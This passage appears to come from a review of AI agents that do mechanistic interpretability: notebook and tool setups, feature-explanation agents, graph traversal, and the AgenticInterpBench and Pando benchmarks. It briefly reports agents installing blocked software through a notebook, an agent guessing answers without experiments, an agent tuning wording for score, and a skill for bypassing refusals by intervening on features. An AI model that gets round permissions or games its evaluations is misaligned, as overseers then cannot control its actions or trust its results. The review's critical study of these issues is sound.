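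HyVE's fixed stages matter as much as its tools. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, without imposing HyVE's workflow. It ran an intervention in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other four guessed the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. It described individual components less well than HyVE did but identified the overall task as often, so a correct answer doesn't show that an agent ran an intervention.

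### A notebook that stays open

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, built an agent called Scribe that works in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code, results and notes. The notebook is connected to a running session that keeps its variables in memory. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes access to such a notebook as the biggest lesson from the team's first months of using agents for research.

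The main advantage of a notebook is speed. Loading a large model can take minutes, and if a script fails after that, the agent has to start again from the beginning. In a notebook, it can correct and re-run a single cell. The notebook also returns images, which helps when an experiment produces a plot.

Scribe's other advantage is that it leaves a readable record. Goodfire found that agents using scripts tended to leave near-duplicate files with names like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py". Scribe keeps each experiment in one notebook, named with a timestamp and a description. A reviewer can see the code beside its result, which is important because Goodfire considers human checking the main bottleneck. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that evaluates interpretability research and uses Scribe because the notebooks show errors and the order of execution.

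Goodfire's claims come from its own experience, not from a controlled comparison with scripts. Saved state also creates a risk that HyVE avoids by starting afresh. An intervention that an agent forgets to undo may still be active in a later experiment, and a person reading the notebook could easily miss it.

An agent can also use a live session to get around its permissions. Goodfire saw agents that were blocked from installing software through the normal command line install it from inside the notebook instead. It recommends custom security checks or running the notebook in a sandbox, a restricted environment. *The Story is Not the Science* addresses a related risk, that its evaluation agent might change the files it was evaluating, by restricting the agent's file access and tracking every change.

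### Cheap calls for single features

Much of a graph reader's work is finding out what each feature responds to. Researchers have recently built two agents to do this and tested them mostly on features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it learns to reconstruct the activations at one point in the model instead of approximating a layer's computation.

On the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent with tools modelled on what a person can do on Neuronpedia. It can look up the passages that activate a feature, including ones that activate it only weakly. It can see which output tokens the feature promotes, steer the model with the feature, and score a draft explanation. Its most useful tool tests a hypothesis on new text in four ways:

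- sentences that should activate the feature
- sentences that should not
- pairs of sentences that differ only in the element the hypothesis names
- sentences designed to break the hypothesis

In one case, the agent used sentences about music videos to show that a feature responded to recorded evidence, not to the word "video".

Parkhamchuk and Payne decided against giving the agent a full notebook. Explaining one feature in Gemma-2 2B already cost between $0.39 and $1.70 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and they expected general-purpose code to be slower and more expensive. Separate tool calls also leave a transcript that people can read and debug. Fixing the mistakes they were targeting required particular kinds of evidence, such as weak activations, but not arbitrary computation.

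Cost matters even more for whole graphs. Birardi and Paulo's pipeline grouped 458 features on the Dallas prompt. Investigating each one separately would cost roughly $180 to $780 at Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices, while Patel and colleagues' fixed pipeline labels a whole graph for less than a dollar. An agent reading a graph therefore has to choose which features to investigate individually.

The scoring tool rated descriptions by how well they predicted which text activated the feature. Steering didn't raise these scores, so the agent rarely used it. In one run, the agent rephrased an explanation 45 times trying to get a 2% improvement, without investigating further.

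Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, also deal with the step before this, finding a feature worth explaining. Their system, InterpAgent, has a supervisor and two sub-agents. When a user asks for, say, features related to Spanish, the first sub-agent, FeatureFinder, runs the studied model on groups of prompts and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active on one group than on the others. The second, FeatureExplainer, tests competing explanations of a chosen feature. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls for each explanation, then ranks the explanations on seven measures. If very different explanations do about equally well, it reports them all and marks the feature as polysemantic. For one feature, it narrowed a general label to "Spanish verb forms expressing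 desire".

Steering is optional in both single-feature agents. That is reasonable for describing what activates a feature, but an agent reading a graph also needs to know whether the feature affects the answer.

### Following edges through a graph

Circuit Oracle (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) is a system of several agents that works directly on attribution graphs. It answers questions about a model in plain language, such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" It finds the answer by multi-hop traversal, moving from a node to the nodes connected to it, then to the nodes connected to those, and so on.

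The system handles each kind of task with a "skill", a written prompt paired with tools for that task, such as steering with transcoder features. Tan and colleagues wrote skills for three tasks:

- finding spurious features that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, relies on
- getting a model to reveal a secret word it had been trained not to say
- getting past a model's refusals by intervening on its features

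Circuit Oracle reportedly did as well as or better than specialised methods that don't use the graph. Adding a new task requires writing a new skill but not training a model, so the quality of an investigation depends partly on how well a person has written the skill and chosen its tools.

Traversal suits a graph because most steps take little compute. Once software has computed the graph, looking up a node's strongest inputs only requires reading a stored file, and the studied model has to run again only for interventions or new prompts. The *circuit-tracer* library from Hanna and colleagues provides the basic operations. It computes a graph from up to ten likely output tokens, with at most 7,500 feature nodes by default, prunes the graph, and can set chosen features to new values while the model runs.

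### Tool servers and libraries

Agents increasingly reach such software through tool servers, which follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. A developer writes the server once, and any compatible agent can discover and call its tools. Scribe's notebook works this way, as do Parkhamchuk and Payne's feature tools.

*NeuronScope MCP Server*, a small open-source project from 2026, offers four tools for open models. The first ranks the attention heads and neurons behind a prediction, the second gives activation statistics for every layer, and the third sets a component to zero and reports how the answer changes. The fourth combines ranking and removal to build a rough circuit of components. For "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Japan is", the first tool reports that GPT-2 predicts "Tokyo" and that head 8 in layer 9 contributes most. The tools return results and errors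 in a fixed format that a program can parse. The fourth tool's output includes a caveat that it tests components only one at a time.

NeuronScope doesn't build attribution graphs. Its documentation, which compares it with other projects as of August 2026, lists no tool server for circuit-tracer and only an unofficial one for Neuronpedia, which has a web API. Software can read the graphs easily, since Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes a standard file format for graphs and feature details. But a team that wants an agent to read them may still have to build its own tools or let the agent write code.

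Some developers prefer to let the agent write code. According to the documentation for mlxterp, an interpretability library, a coding agent can import it directly, without a tool server. mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide* describes ready-made sequences of experiments that return a short summary as well as the full data. It also describes a set-up for overnight runs, in which a person writes the research question and a file that loads the model and defines the measurements. The agent edits only the experiment file, which makes it harder for the agent to get a good result by changing the measurements. It adds each result to a log without changing earlier entries.

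### An imagined investigation of the Dallas graph

The following example investigation uses invented tool names, results and numbers, but existing software can perform the operations. The agent's task is to find out how a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

1. `summary()` returns the likeliest next tokens, with "Austin" at 0.44, and the size of the pruned graph, which has 300 nodes. It doesn't list them.
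2. `inputs("Austin", 8)` returns the eight nodes with the strongest edges into "Austin". Three have the label "Texas", two "say a capital", one "Dallas" and one "legal text". The last is an error node.
3. `feature("legal text")` returns five passages that activate the feature, all from Texas court rulings. The feature could stand for Texas or for legal language.
4. `activation("legal text", prompts)` runs the feature on three sentences the agent has written, about a Texas court, an Ohio court and a Texas barbecue. The feature is active on the first and third, so the agent changes the label to "Texas".
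5. `save_note()` stores the new label and the evidence for it.
6. `inputs("Texas", 8)` returns mostly "Dallas" features. The agent now has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", as well as the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the second result.
7. `intervene()` sets the four "Texas" features to zero. The probability of "Austin" falls to 0.15.
8. `intervene()` does the same to four random features from the same layers. "Austin" stays at 0.41.
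9. `intervene()` replaces the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. The likeliest answer becomes "Sacramento".
10. `read_notes()` returns the saved findings, and the agent writes its mechanism claim, including the shortcut and the strengths it used.

A fixed pipeline couldn't make the fourth call, because the agent wrote those sentences to settle a question that came up during the investigation. The eighth call is a control, which is easy to skip. Without it, the drop in the seventh call would be weak evidence, since Birardi and Paulo found that intervening on random features often removed the original answer too.

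The agent looked at few of the 300 nodes. If the ninth-strongest edge led to a separate mechanism, the agent would have missed it, and readers could not tell from its final claim. The error node is another gap in its analysis.

Haklay and colleagues' menu would not support the calls about features, but it could help identify which attention heads carry the information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, a question the graph leaves open. An agent in a notebook could do both, but it would have to write and debug the code for each step.

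### Fitting a graph into the context

An agent can't easily read a whole graph at once. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces a library for training cross-layer transcoders, notes that attribution graphs quickly grow to hundreds of nodes, and Birardi and Paulo put the number at thousands even for short prompts, before grouping. If 300 features each came with 200 tokens of example passages and promoted tokens, the features alone would fill 60,000 tokens, not counting the edges, and would stay in the agent's context at every later step.

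*Context Compaction Theory* points out that a model's reasoning often gets worse well before its input reaches the maximum length, a problem known as context rot. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw this in runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens. The agent lost track of early findings and gave too much weight to the latest ones. In several runs it found a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it, and ended with a worse one.

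The simplest remedy is to prune harder, but that also removes parts of the mechanism. An agent could instead read the features in batches, as Patel and colleagues' pipeline does, or start from a few dozen labelled groups like those *ADAG* produces. An agent that starts from groups relies on them being right, and it needs a way to inspect their members.

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent one tool to save observations during a run and another to retrieve them before it wrote its explanation. They report that retrieving the notes consistently improved the result. Notes and logs can also carry findings from one session to the next, although Goodfire considers long-term memory a crucial limitation of current agents.

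Sub-agents divide up the reading. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando separated finding features from explaining them partly because, in a single agent, evidence from the search would crowd the context and make the explanations worse. HyVE and Haklay and colleagues' agent likewise analyse one component at a time, then combine the descriptions. However, whatever writes the final account sees only summaries, so if one sub-agent leaves out a detail that matters only in combination with another's findings, the connection is lost.

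Traversal keeps each result small by returning only a node's neighbourhood. It works best when the agent has a specific question and so knows where to start. For open-ended exploration, Patel and colleagues instead used their pipeline to annotate 1,000 graphs of Gemma-2 2B completing text from Wikipedia, then had a language model read the annotations and flag interesting graphs for people to review.

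## How well do agents explain circuits whose workings are known in advance?

There is no definitive description of the procedures a model learns in training. If an agent reports that an attention head copies a name, the claim can only be checked against someone else's account, which may also be wrong. Haklay and colleagues name this lack of clear ground truth as one reason interpretability agents are hard to evaluate. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the algorithm first, building it into a small transformer, and giving that transformer to the agent.

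### Planting a circuit

Researchers usually write the planted algorithm in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language whose operations correspond to computations a transformer can perform. Some operations act on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select positions and average the values there, as an attention head does.

The small model in which HyVE found a detector for "x" began as a RASP program that outputs the running fraction of "x" tokens. For the input "c x a", the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The program has two steps:

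1. At each position, record 1 if the token is "x" and 0 if it isn't. This gives 0, 1, 0.
2. At each position, average those records over that position and all earlier ones. This gives 0, then (0 + 1)/2, then (0 + 1 + 0)/3.

*Tracr* (2023) compiles a program like this into transformer weights without any training. The first step becomes an MLP layer and the second becomes an attention head in the next layer, so the role of each part is known exactly.

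The resulting network doesn't look much like a trained one. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled transformers use only hard attention, in which a head either attends to a position or ignores it, and they often have more layers than they need. An agent might explain such a network well only because the network is tidy.

*InterpBench* (2024) addresses this with strict interchange intervention training, which trains a more ordinary transformer to match the compiled one part by part. Suppose the new model's first MLP layer is meant to detect "x". During training, the software runs the model on "c x a" but replaces that layer's output with its output on "c b a". The same swap changes the compiled model's answer to 0, 0, 0, so training pushes the new model towards that answer too. The method is "strict" because it also penalises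 any effect that components outside the circuit have on the output. The resulting weights are close to those of a normally trained transformer, but researchers still know which component does what. The collection contains 86 such models.

### The benchmark

AgenticInterpBench, which Khan and colleagues released in June 2026, uses 84 of these models. They left out the two that perform indirect object identification, GPT-2's well-known task, because an agent might remember the published explanation. For each of the 163 components in the remaining circuits, they identified the RASP variable it implements, wrote a short note on its role, and assigned one of five tags.

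| Tag | Type of component | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPER | MLP layer | Turns the value at each position into another value | 72 |
| COMBINER | MLP layer | Merges two or more earlier signals | 33 |
| AGGREGATOR | Attention head | Summarises several positions as one quantity, such as a count | 32 |
| INDICATOR | MLP layer | Detects a property of a token and gives a yes-or-no signal | 15 |
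| ROUTER | Attention head | Moves content from one position to another | 11 |

The circuits are small, with 1.94 components on average and ten in the largest. The agent is told where the circuit is and sees five example inputs with their outputs, but gets no description of the task. It has to return a tag and a note for each component, then say what the whole circuit does.

Khan and colleagues score the three kinds of answer separately. Tag accuracy is the share of tags that match. For description quality, they grade each note as wrong, partly correct or correct, then rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. Task accuracy is the share of circuits for which the agent identified the overall task.

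HyVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, wrote a partly correct note on the running-fraction circuit. It was right about the MLP layer, and right that the attention head combines information from earlier positions into a running fraction. But it claimed that the head attends mostly to the "x" positions, when the head attends equally to all positions so far.

The mistake matters because a head's attention weights add up to 1. If the head attended almost entirely to "x" positions, the average it computes would be close to 1 whether "x" made up a tenth of the sequence or nine tenths. The agent proposed replacing the head's output with its average and checking whether the running fraction became less accurate. That would show whether the head is needed, but not how it spreads its attention. Looking at the attention weights on a single mixed sequence would have shown that.

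### HyVE's scores

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models.

| Language model | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The tag scores look better than they are, because an agent could get most of the tags right without running any experiments. Always answering MAPPER would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%. In this benchmark, only attention heads can be AGGREGATORs or ROUTERs, and the agent knows which components are heads. Answering AGGREGATOR for every head and MAPPER for every MLP layer would be right for 104 components, or 64%. Qwen's score of 0.67 is only about five components better than this, and Claude's 0.79 is about 25 better.

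Task accuracy has a different weakness, because the agent can often work out the task from the five examples. HyVE is even instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with what it found inside the model. The examples may explain why Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did, even though it often skipped interventions.

Description quality is therefore the best measure of whether an agent understood the circuit, and each of the four models had its lowest or joint-lowest score on it. The best score was 0.59, on circuits that had about two components each and whose location the agent already knew.

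The explanations were cheap compared with expert time. A run over all 84 circuits cost about $148 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($1.76 per circuit) and about $34 with Gemini 3.1 Pro ($0.40 per circuit).

### Can the judges be trusted?

Language models also graded the notes and task descriptions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each compared every answer with the reference, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores. They considered it worse to credit a false claim about a mechanism than to undervalue an incomplete one. Keeping the lower score also limits self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour their own writing. This was a concern because both judges were also being tested.

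There were small signs that the judges favored their own models. Each judge gave its own model a higher task accuracy than the other judge did. GPT-5.4 scored itself 0.73, while Gemini gave it 0.67. Gemini scored itself 0.90, while GPT-5.4 gave it 0.85. But both judges ranked the four models in the same order on this measure. On descriptions, Gemini was generally the more lenient judge, including towards GPT-5.4.

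As a check on the model judges, two computer science graduate students rated HyVE's answers on ten circuits, which comprised 68 notes and 40 task descriptions, without knowing which model had written them. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. When the lower of the students' scores was compared with the lower of the model judges' scores, kappa was 0.76 for notes and 0.80 for task descriptions. The students agreed with each other more, at 0.83 for notes and 0.96 for task descriptions.

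The judges can therefore stand in for people when there is a reference answer to compare with, but they may be much less useful without one. Khan and colleagues also asked people and models to rate whether each planned experiment would test its hypothesis. For these ratings, the kappa was only 0.44 between people and judges and 0.37 between the two people. The researchers left this rating out of the benchmark's official scores.

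### Removing stages

Khan and colleagues next tested how much each part of HyVE's workflow contributes. One version skipped the observation stage and went straight to a hypothesis. The other skipped validation and accepted the first hypothesis. The table shows task accuracy.

| Language model | Full HyVE | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
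| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Every change lowered the score, by between 1 and 18 percentage points. Only the drops for Claude and Gemini are large enough to take seriously. When the researchers repeated the full workflow three times on 31 of the circuits, GPT-5.4's task accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 points, about as much as it lost in either ablation. Qwen's losses amount to one or two circuits.

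Validation improved the notes only modestly. Without it, description quality fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for Claude, from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemini, and by 0.01 for the other two. Most of the score therefore came from the first hypothesis, formed before any intervention. On circuits this simple, a good guess is often right. Khan and colleagues argue that an agent should still validate its guess before anyone accepts it as an explanation of the mechanism. This is reasonable, because a reader without an answer key can't tell which guesses are right.

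### A circuit in a real language model

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta trained in the normal way. The task was to complete sums such as "12+30+7=". An earlier study had found a small set of components that performs most of this computation, and Khan and colleagues chose ten components for the agent to explain.

Nobody planted this mechanism, so the researchers worked out the correct explanation themselves by running interventions on 99 sums that the model got right. Three attention heads each carry one of the numbers to the end of the prompt. Silencing the head that carries the first number, for example, cut accuracy from 100% to 19%. Two more heads are backups for the third number. Silencing one of them, head 31 in layer 15, had little effect on its own, but it cut accuracy from 75% to 41% when the main head for the third number was already silenced.

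The other five components are later in the model. One is an MLP layer that contributes to the calculation without writing the answer itself. The researchers included the remaining four as decoys. When they applied the logit lens to one decoy, the MLP in layer 31, the right answer was among the top five tokens 57% of the time, but silencing that MLP lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

Three people rated HyVE's notes, and the majority verdict counted.

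| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's result is impressive because the backup heads are hard to explain. Claude first hypothesized that one of them was a main carrier of the third number. When silencing that head had no effect, Claude proposed that it was a backup, silenced it together with the other two carriers, and saw accuracy fall further.

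Gemini, which wrote the best notes on the planted circuits, got seven of the ten components wrong on the real circuit, often because it treated a suggestive signal, such as a logit-lens result, as proof of a causal role. The exact ranking means little with one circuit and ten components, but the reversal suggests that scores on planted circuits poorly predict which model will do best on a real one. The planted circuits contain no decoys of this kind, because their training method penalises any component outside the circuit that affects the output.

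### How realistic are planted circuits?

*InterpBench* acknowledges that its models are very small and that each contains only one algorithm, whereas a real language model does many things at once. It presents them as a minimum standard, reasoning that a method that fails on them won't work on large models. Success on them is much weaker evidence that a method will work on large models.

Some evidence suggests that RASP programs resemble what small transformers learn on their own. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote trained transformers as RASP programs, then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough to do the task. They often recovered a simple program when the transformer had learned a method that also worked on longer inputs. These were again small models trained on algorithmic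 tasks and artificial languages, so the result doesn't extend to a model that has learned to write English.

More recent work with stronger models suggests that how a network got its weights makes a large difference to how well agents can explain it. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a network that plays the video game Breakout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the network's weights directly, without training, and only about 4% of them were non-zero. The researchers gave the weights to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Each translated the network into a short Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four.

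Astra did much worse on networks that had learned new games by training. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player hits a mole by standing on it and doing nothing. In all three runs Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it reported that stepping on a mole was enough to collect it. Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra had mostly read the layout of the board from the first layer and missed how the game works. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because Astra had no code tools in the second. Even so, planted circuits are likely to be easier to read the more they look like code written by a programmer.

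*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets ten tasks in which an agent must work out what a network does from its weights alone. They include finding induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, but GPT-6.1-sol attempted each task only once. Finding a head or naming a network's purpose is also easier than explaining a circuit step by step.

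Planted answers can also be too easy to guess. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small image classifiers. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, it identified the dataset and correctly separated the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. The model still found the two groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes it went on to interpret because it had assumed the usual order. A similar change would improve benchmarks like AgenticInterpBench, where even unfamiliar circuits perform familiar tasks such as counting and sorting.

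### From circuits to features and graphs

Attribution graphs are much harder to explain than these circuits. HyVE starts with about two components, already marked as important, and can test each on any number of inputs. A graph reader starts with hundreds of features for one prompt and has to decide which of them matter, what to call them and how they connect. HyVE's scores measure whether an agent can work out what a given component does, but not whether it can find the right components.

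*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the searching step. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a mid-sized open model from Google. The agent writes test sentences, sees which features they activate, and submits one feature. The benchmark has 20 concepts, each with a reference feature chosen by a human expert.

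The overall score is the average of three parts:

- Rank compares how strongly the feature responds, relative to all the others, with the expert's feature. The score is 100 × 2e / (e + s), where e is the average rank of the expert's feature on texts about the concept and s is that of the submitted one. If the expert's feature ranks 10th and the agent's 30th, the agent gets 50.
- Activation measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from similar texts that don't. A perfect separation scores 100 and a random one scores 0.
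- Steering measures how much more the concept appears in the model's writing when the researchers amplify the feature, compared with no change or a random change of the same size.

The best of ten agents, Moonshot's Kimi K3, averaged 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for the expert. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were less than a point behind Kimi K3. The agents' best activation score, 92.9, was close to the expert's 98.9, but their best steering score was only 31.5, against the expert's 57.8. The steering gap matters for reading graphs because an edge is a claim about what a feature causes, not just about when it is active.

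The expert's choice isn't necessarily the best one, though. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a different feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). It scored only 4 on rank because it responded weakly, which lowered the overall score for the task to 64.2. For someone who wants to make the model write Portuguese, Sol's feature may be the better choice.

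*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark that comes closest to combining planted answers with attribution graphs. Its 720 models are copies of Gemma-2 2B, each fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might approve a request if oversight is low and logging is off, and ignore the other eight facts in the prompt. GPT-5.1 had to infer a model's rule from ten of its decisions, and another language model then used the inferred rule to predict further decisions. In some runs GPT-5.1 also received the output of one interpretability tool, such as circuit-tracer's attribution graphs for the same ten prompts.

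For models that had no training in explaining themselves, predictions were right 73.3% of the time with the graphs and 75.0% without them, a difference within the margin of error. The graphs also didn't make GPT-5.1 better at naming which facts the rule used. A simpler method, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each fact, did help, and its best version reached 79.7%.

The pipeline was fixed, so GPT-5.1 couldn't follow an edge, test a label or run an intervention. The transcoders may also have contributed to the poor results. Google trained them on the original Gemma, before Zhong and colleagues added the hidden rules, so some of the planted mechanism may have ended up in the error nodes, where no reader could have found it.

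## Does agreement with published human explanations show that an agent read the circuit?

When researchers plant a circuit in a model, they know the correct explanation of it. For the language models people use, the closest substitute is a published analysis in which researchers worked out by hand what each attention head or MLP layer contributes to a task. A replication test gives an agent the same circuit and compares its explanation with the published one. Haklay and colleagues ran such a test in March 2026 and concluded that a good score is weak evidence of understanding.

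### Six published circuits

The agent read component circuits, not attribution graphs. The test used six published analyses.

| Task | Model | Example | Published parts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | "…John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | the same kind of sentence | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | "from the year 1732 to the year 17" → above 32 | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
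| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | "Chief Executive Officer", then "CE" → "O" | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | the colour of one of several listed objects | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | what a given box contains | 61 heads | 4 |

Haklay and colleagues told the agent where every component was. The agent explained the components one at a time, and a language model then sorted the descriptions into named groups. GPT-5, as the judge, matched these descriptions to the human ones. Of the three metrics, the two most relevant here are component functionality accuracy, which measures whether the description of each head or layer fits its published role, and component assignment accuracy, which measures how well the agent's groups agree with the published groups.

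The agent's scores looked competitive with human experts, but so did those of a much simpler system, in which Claude Opus 4.1 wrote explanations from precomputed results in a single prompt, without running any experiments. The agent could design its own experiments but scored no better, so either the experiments added little or the test can't detect what they added.

Some of the published groupings are also easy to match. In the greater-than circuit, all eight heads form one group and all four MLP layers form the other, so a system could sort them perfectly by component type. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 61 heads have the same role, fetching the object from the right box. A system that assigned this role to every head would be right about two-thirds of the time.

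### Errors and gaps in the human answers

The Pythia analysis comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, in which Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether a circuit found in one model survives further training and appears in models of other sizes. This required consistent categories more than exact descriptions, so they scored heads for typical behaviours and applied cut-offs, which they say "can be arbitrary". They labelled one head in layer 2 a previous-token head, meaning that it looks back one token and copies information forward. Haklay and colleagues checked a head with this label on 150 texts and found that it attended mainly to the previous token in only 42% of them, so an agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks.

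The entity-tracking circuit has the same problem on a larger scale. Haklay and colleagues ran all 40 "value fetcher" heads on 500 examples. By my count of their results, only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples. The best head did so in 90%. Another, in layer 24, did so in 17%, and in 66% of examples the word it promoted most was a wrong object from the prompt. The label "value fetcher" fits some of these heads well and others badly, so a judge that treats it as the truth will penalise accurate descriptions of the heads it fits badly.

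A published label can also be true but too narrow. The original analysis of GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit called head 7 in layer 10 a "negative name mover" because the head lowers the score of the name it attends to, usually the correct one. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a more general rule for the same head on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. For "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. This rule accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions in that text.

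The reference answer in the replication test still uses the older account and adds only a hypothesis that such heads guard against overconfidence. An agent that worked out the general rule would have given a better explanation than the reference answer.

The whole indirect-object circuit may be incomplete too. GPT-2 Small chooses the wrong name in about 0.9% of these sentences. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept the published heads, replaced the output of every other head with its average, and compared the circuit's choices with the full model's. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit usually chose the correct name where the model chose the wrong one.

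Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing heads. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on a new set of sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The extra heads brought in influences that the published account leaves out, such as the object being given. For 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, the researchers replaced the information coming from the object word with that from "snack", which restored the correct name in 107 cases. The size of the gap depends on the method, though. The published circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors when they filled in the other heads' outputs from different sentences instead of averages.

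An agent in the replication test couldn't have found these heads, because it received only the published ones.

### Right answer, wrong mechanism

Two explanations can agree on what a head does but disagree on how it does it. When the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, it concluded that the head itself identifies the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name.

Kevin Wang and colleagues, who first mapped the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), give a different account. The head copies whichever name it attends to, and four earlier heads, the S-Inhibition heads, steer its attention away from the giver. Wang and colleagues changed only the signal that these four heads send to the later head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, and found that the four heads are responsible for its preference for the recipient. They also split the signal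 into two parts, one about which name appears twice and the other about that name's position, which together explain the whole average preference.

The agent had therefore credited one head with a choice that other heads make. It explained components one at a time, so none of its experiments would have revealed the error. The judge compared short descriptions, and "promotes the recipient's name" fits both accounts.

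Comparing final answers also ignores how a system reached them. Haklay and colleagues point out that their agent wrote new sentences to test its hypotheses and revised them, which the single prompt could not do, but this did not count toward any metric. Khan and colleagues tried scoring the process directly, on 17 components from their planted circuits. Human raters judged, on a scale from 0 to 2, whether each planned experiment would test the hypothesis. In one plan that earned only partial credit, the hypothesis was that an MLP layer detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. The agent planned to disable the layer and see whether performance fell, which would show that the layer matters but not that it combines anything.

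GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, scoring 1.71 against 1.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it wrote the worst descriptions, partly because nearly half of its code runs failed. Ranking the models by their descriptions alone would have hidden its better planning. The sample is small, but rating the experiments at least distinguishes a sound test from a lucky guess.

### Remembering the paper

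Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the indirect-object circuit. They gave it the circuit's name and one example sentence, without tools or web access. It named the paper and listed the heads by layer and number. The published part of its answer puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups, but adds two extra heads to the group that detects repeated names.

GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately. It correctly named two of the three main heads that copy the recipient's name, but described the "negative name mover" in layer 10 as suppressing the giver's name, which is roughly the opposite of the published finding. The judge's recall is a smaller problem because it is given the reference answer, but it could still lead the judge to interpret a vague description generously.

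This kind of memory is hard to spot in an agent's work, and Haklay and colleagues found it only by asking Claude. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations didn't use the paper's vocabulary, although the single-prompt system once described a head's behaviour as a "name mover" pattern, the paper's term. Both systems also made mistakes, which would normally suggest that they weren't copying.

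One way to keep an agent from recalling a published explanation is to test it on planted circuits, as Khan and colleagues did for their main benchmark. Another is to use a circuit that researchers described only after the agent's training data ended. Khan and colleagues note that this applies to the Llama-3-8B arithmetic circuit on which they tested three commercial models. However, later models may train on the paper, and an agent with web search can look it up. Haklay and colleagues' paper tabulates the heads and their roles in all six of their circuits, so future models may have seen every answer in this test.

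### Guessing from the task

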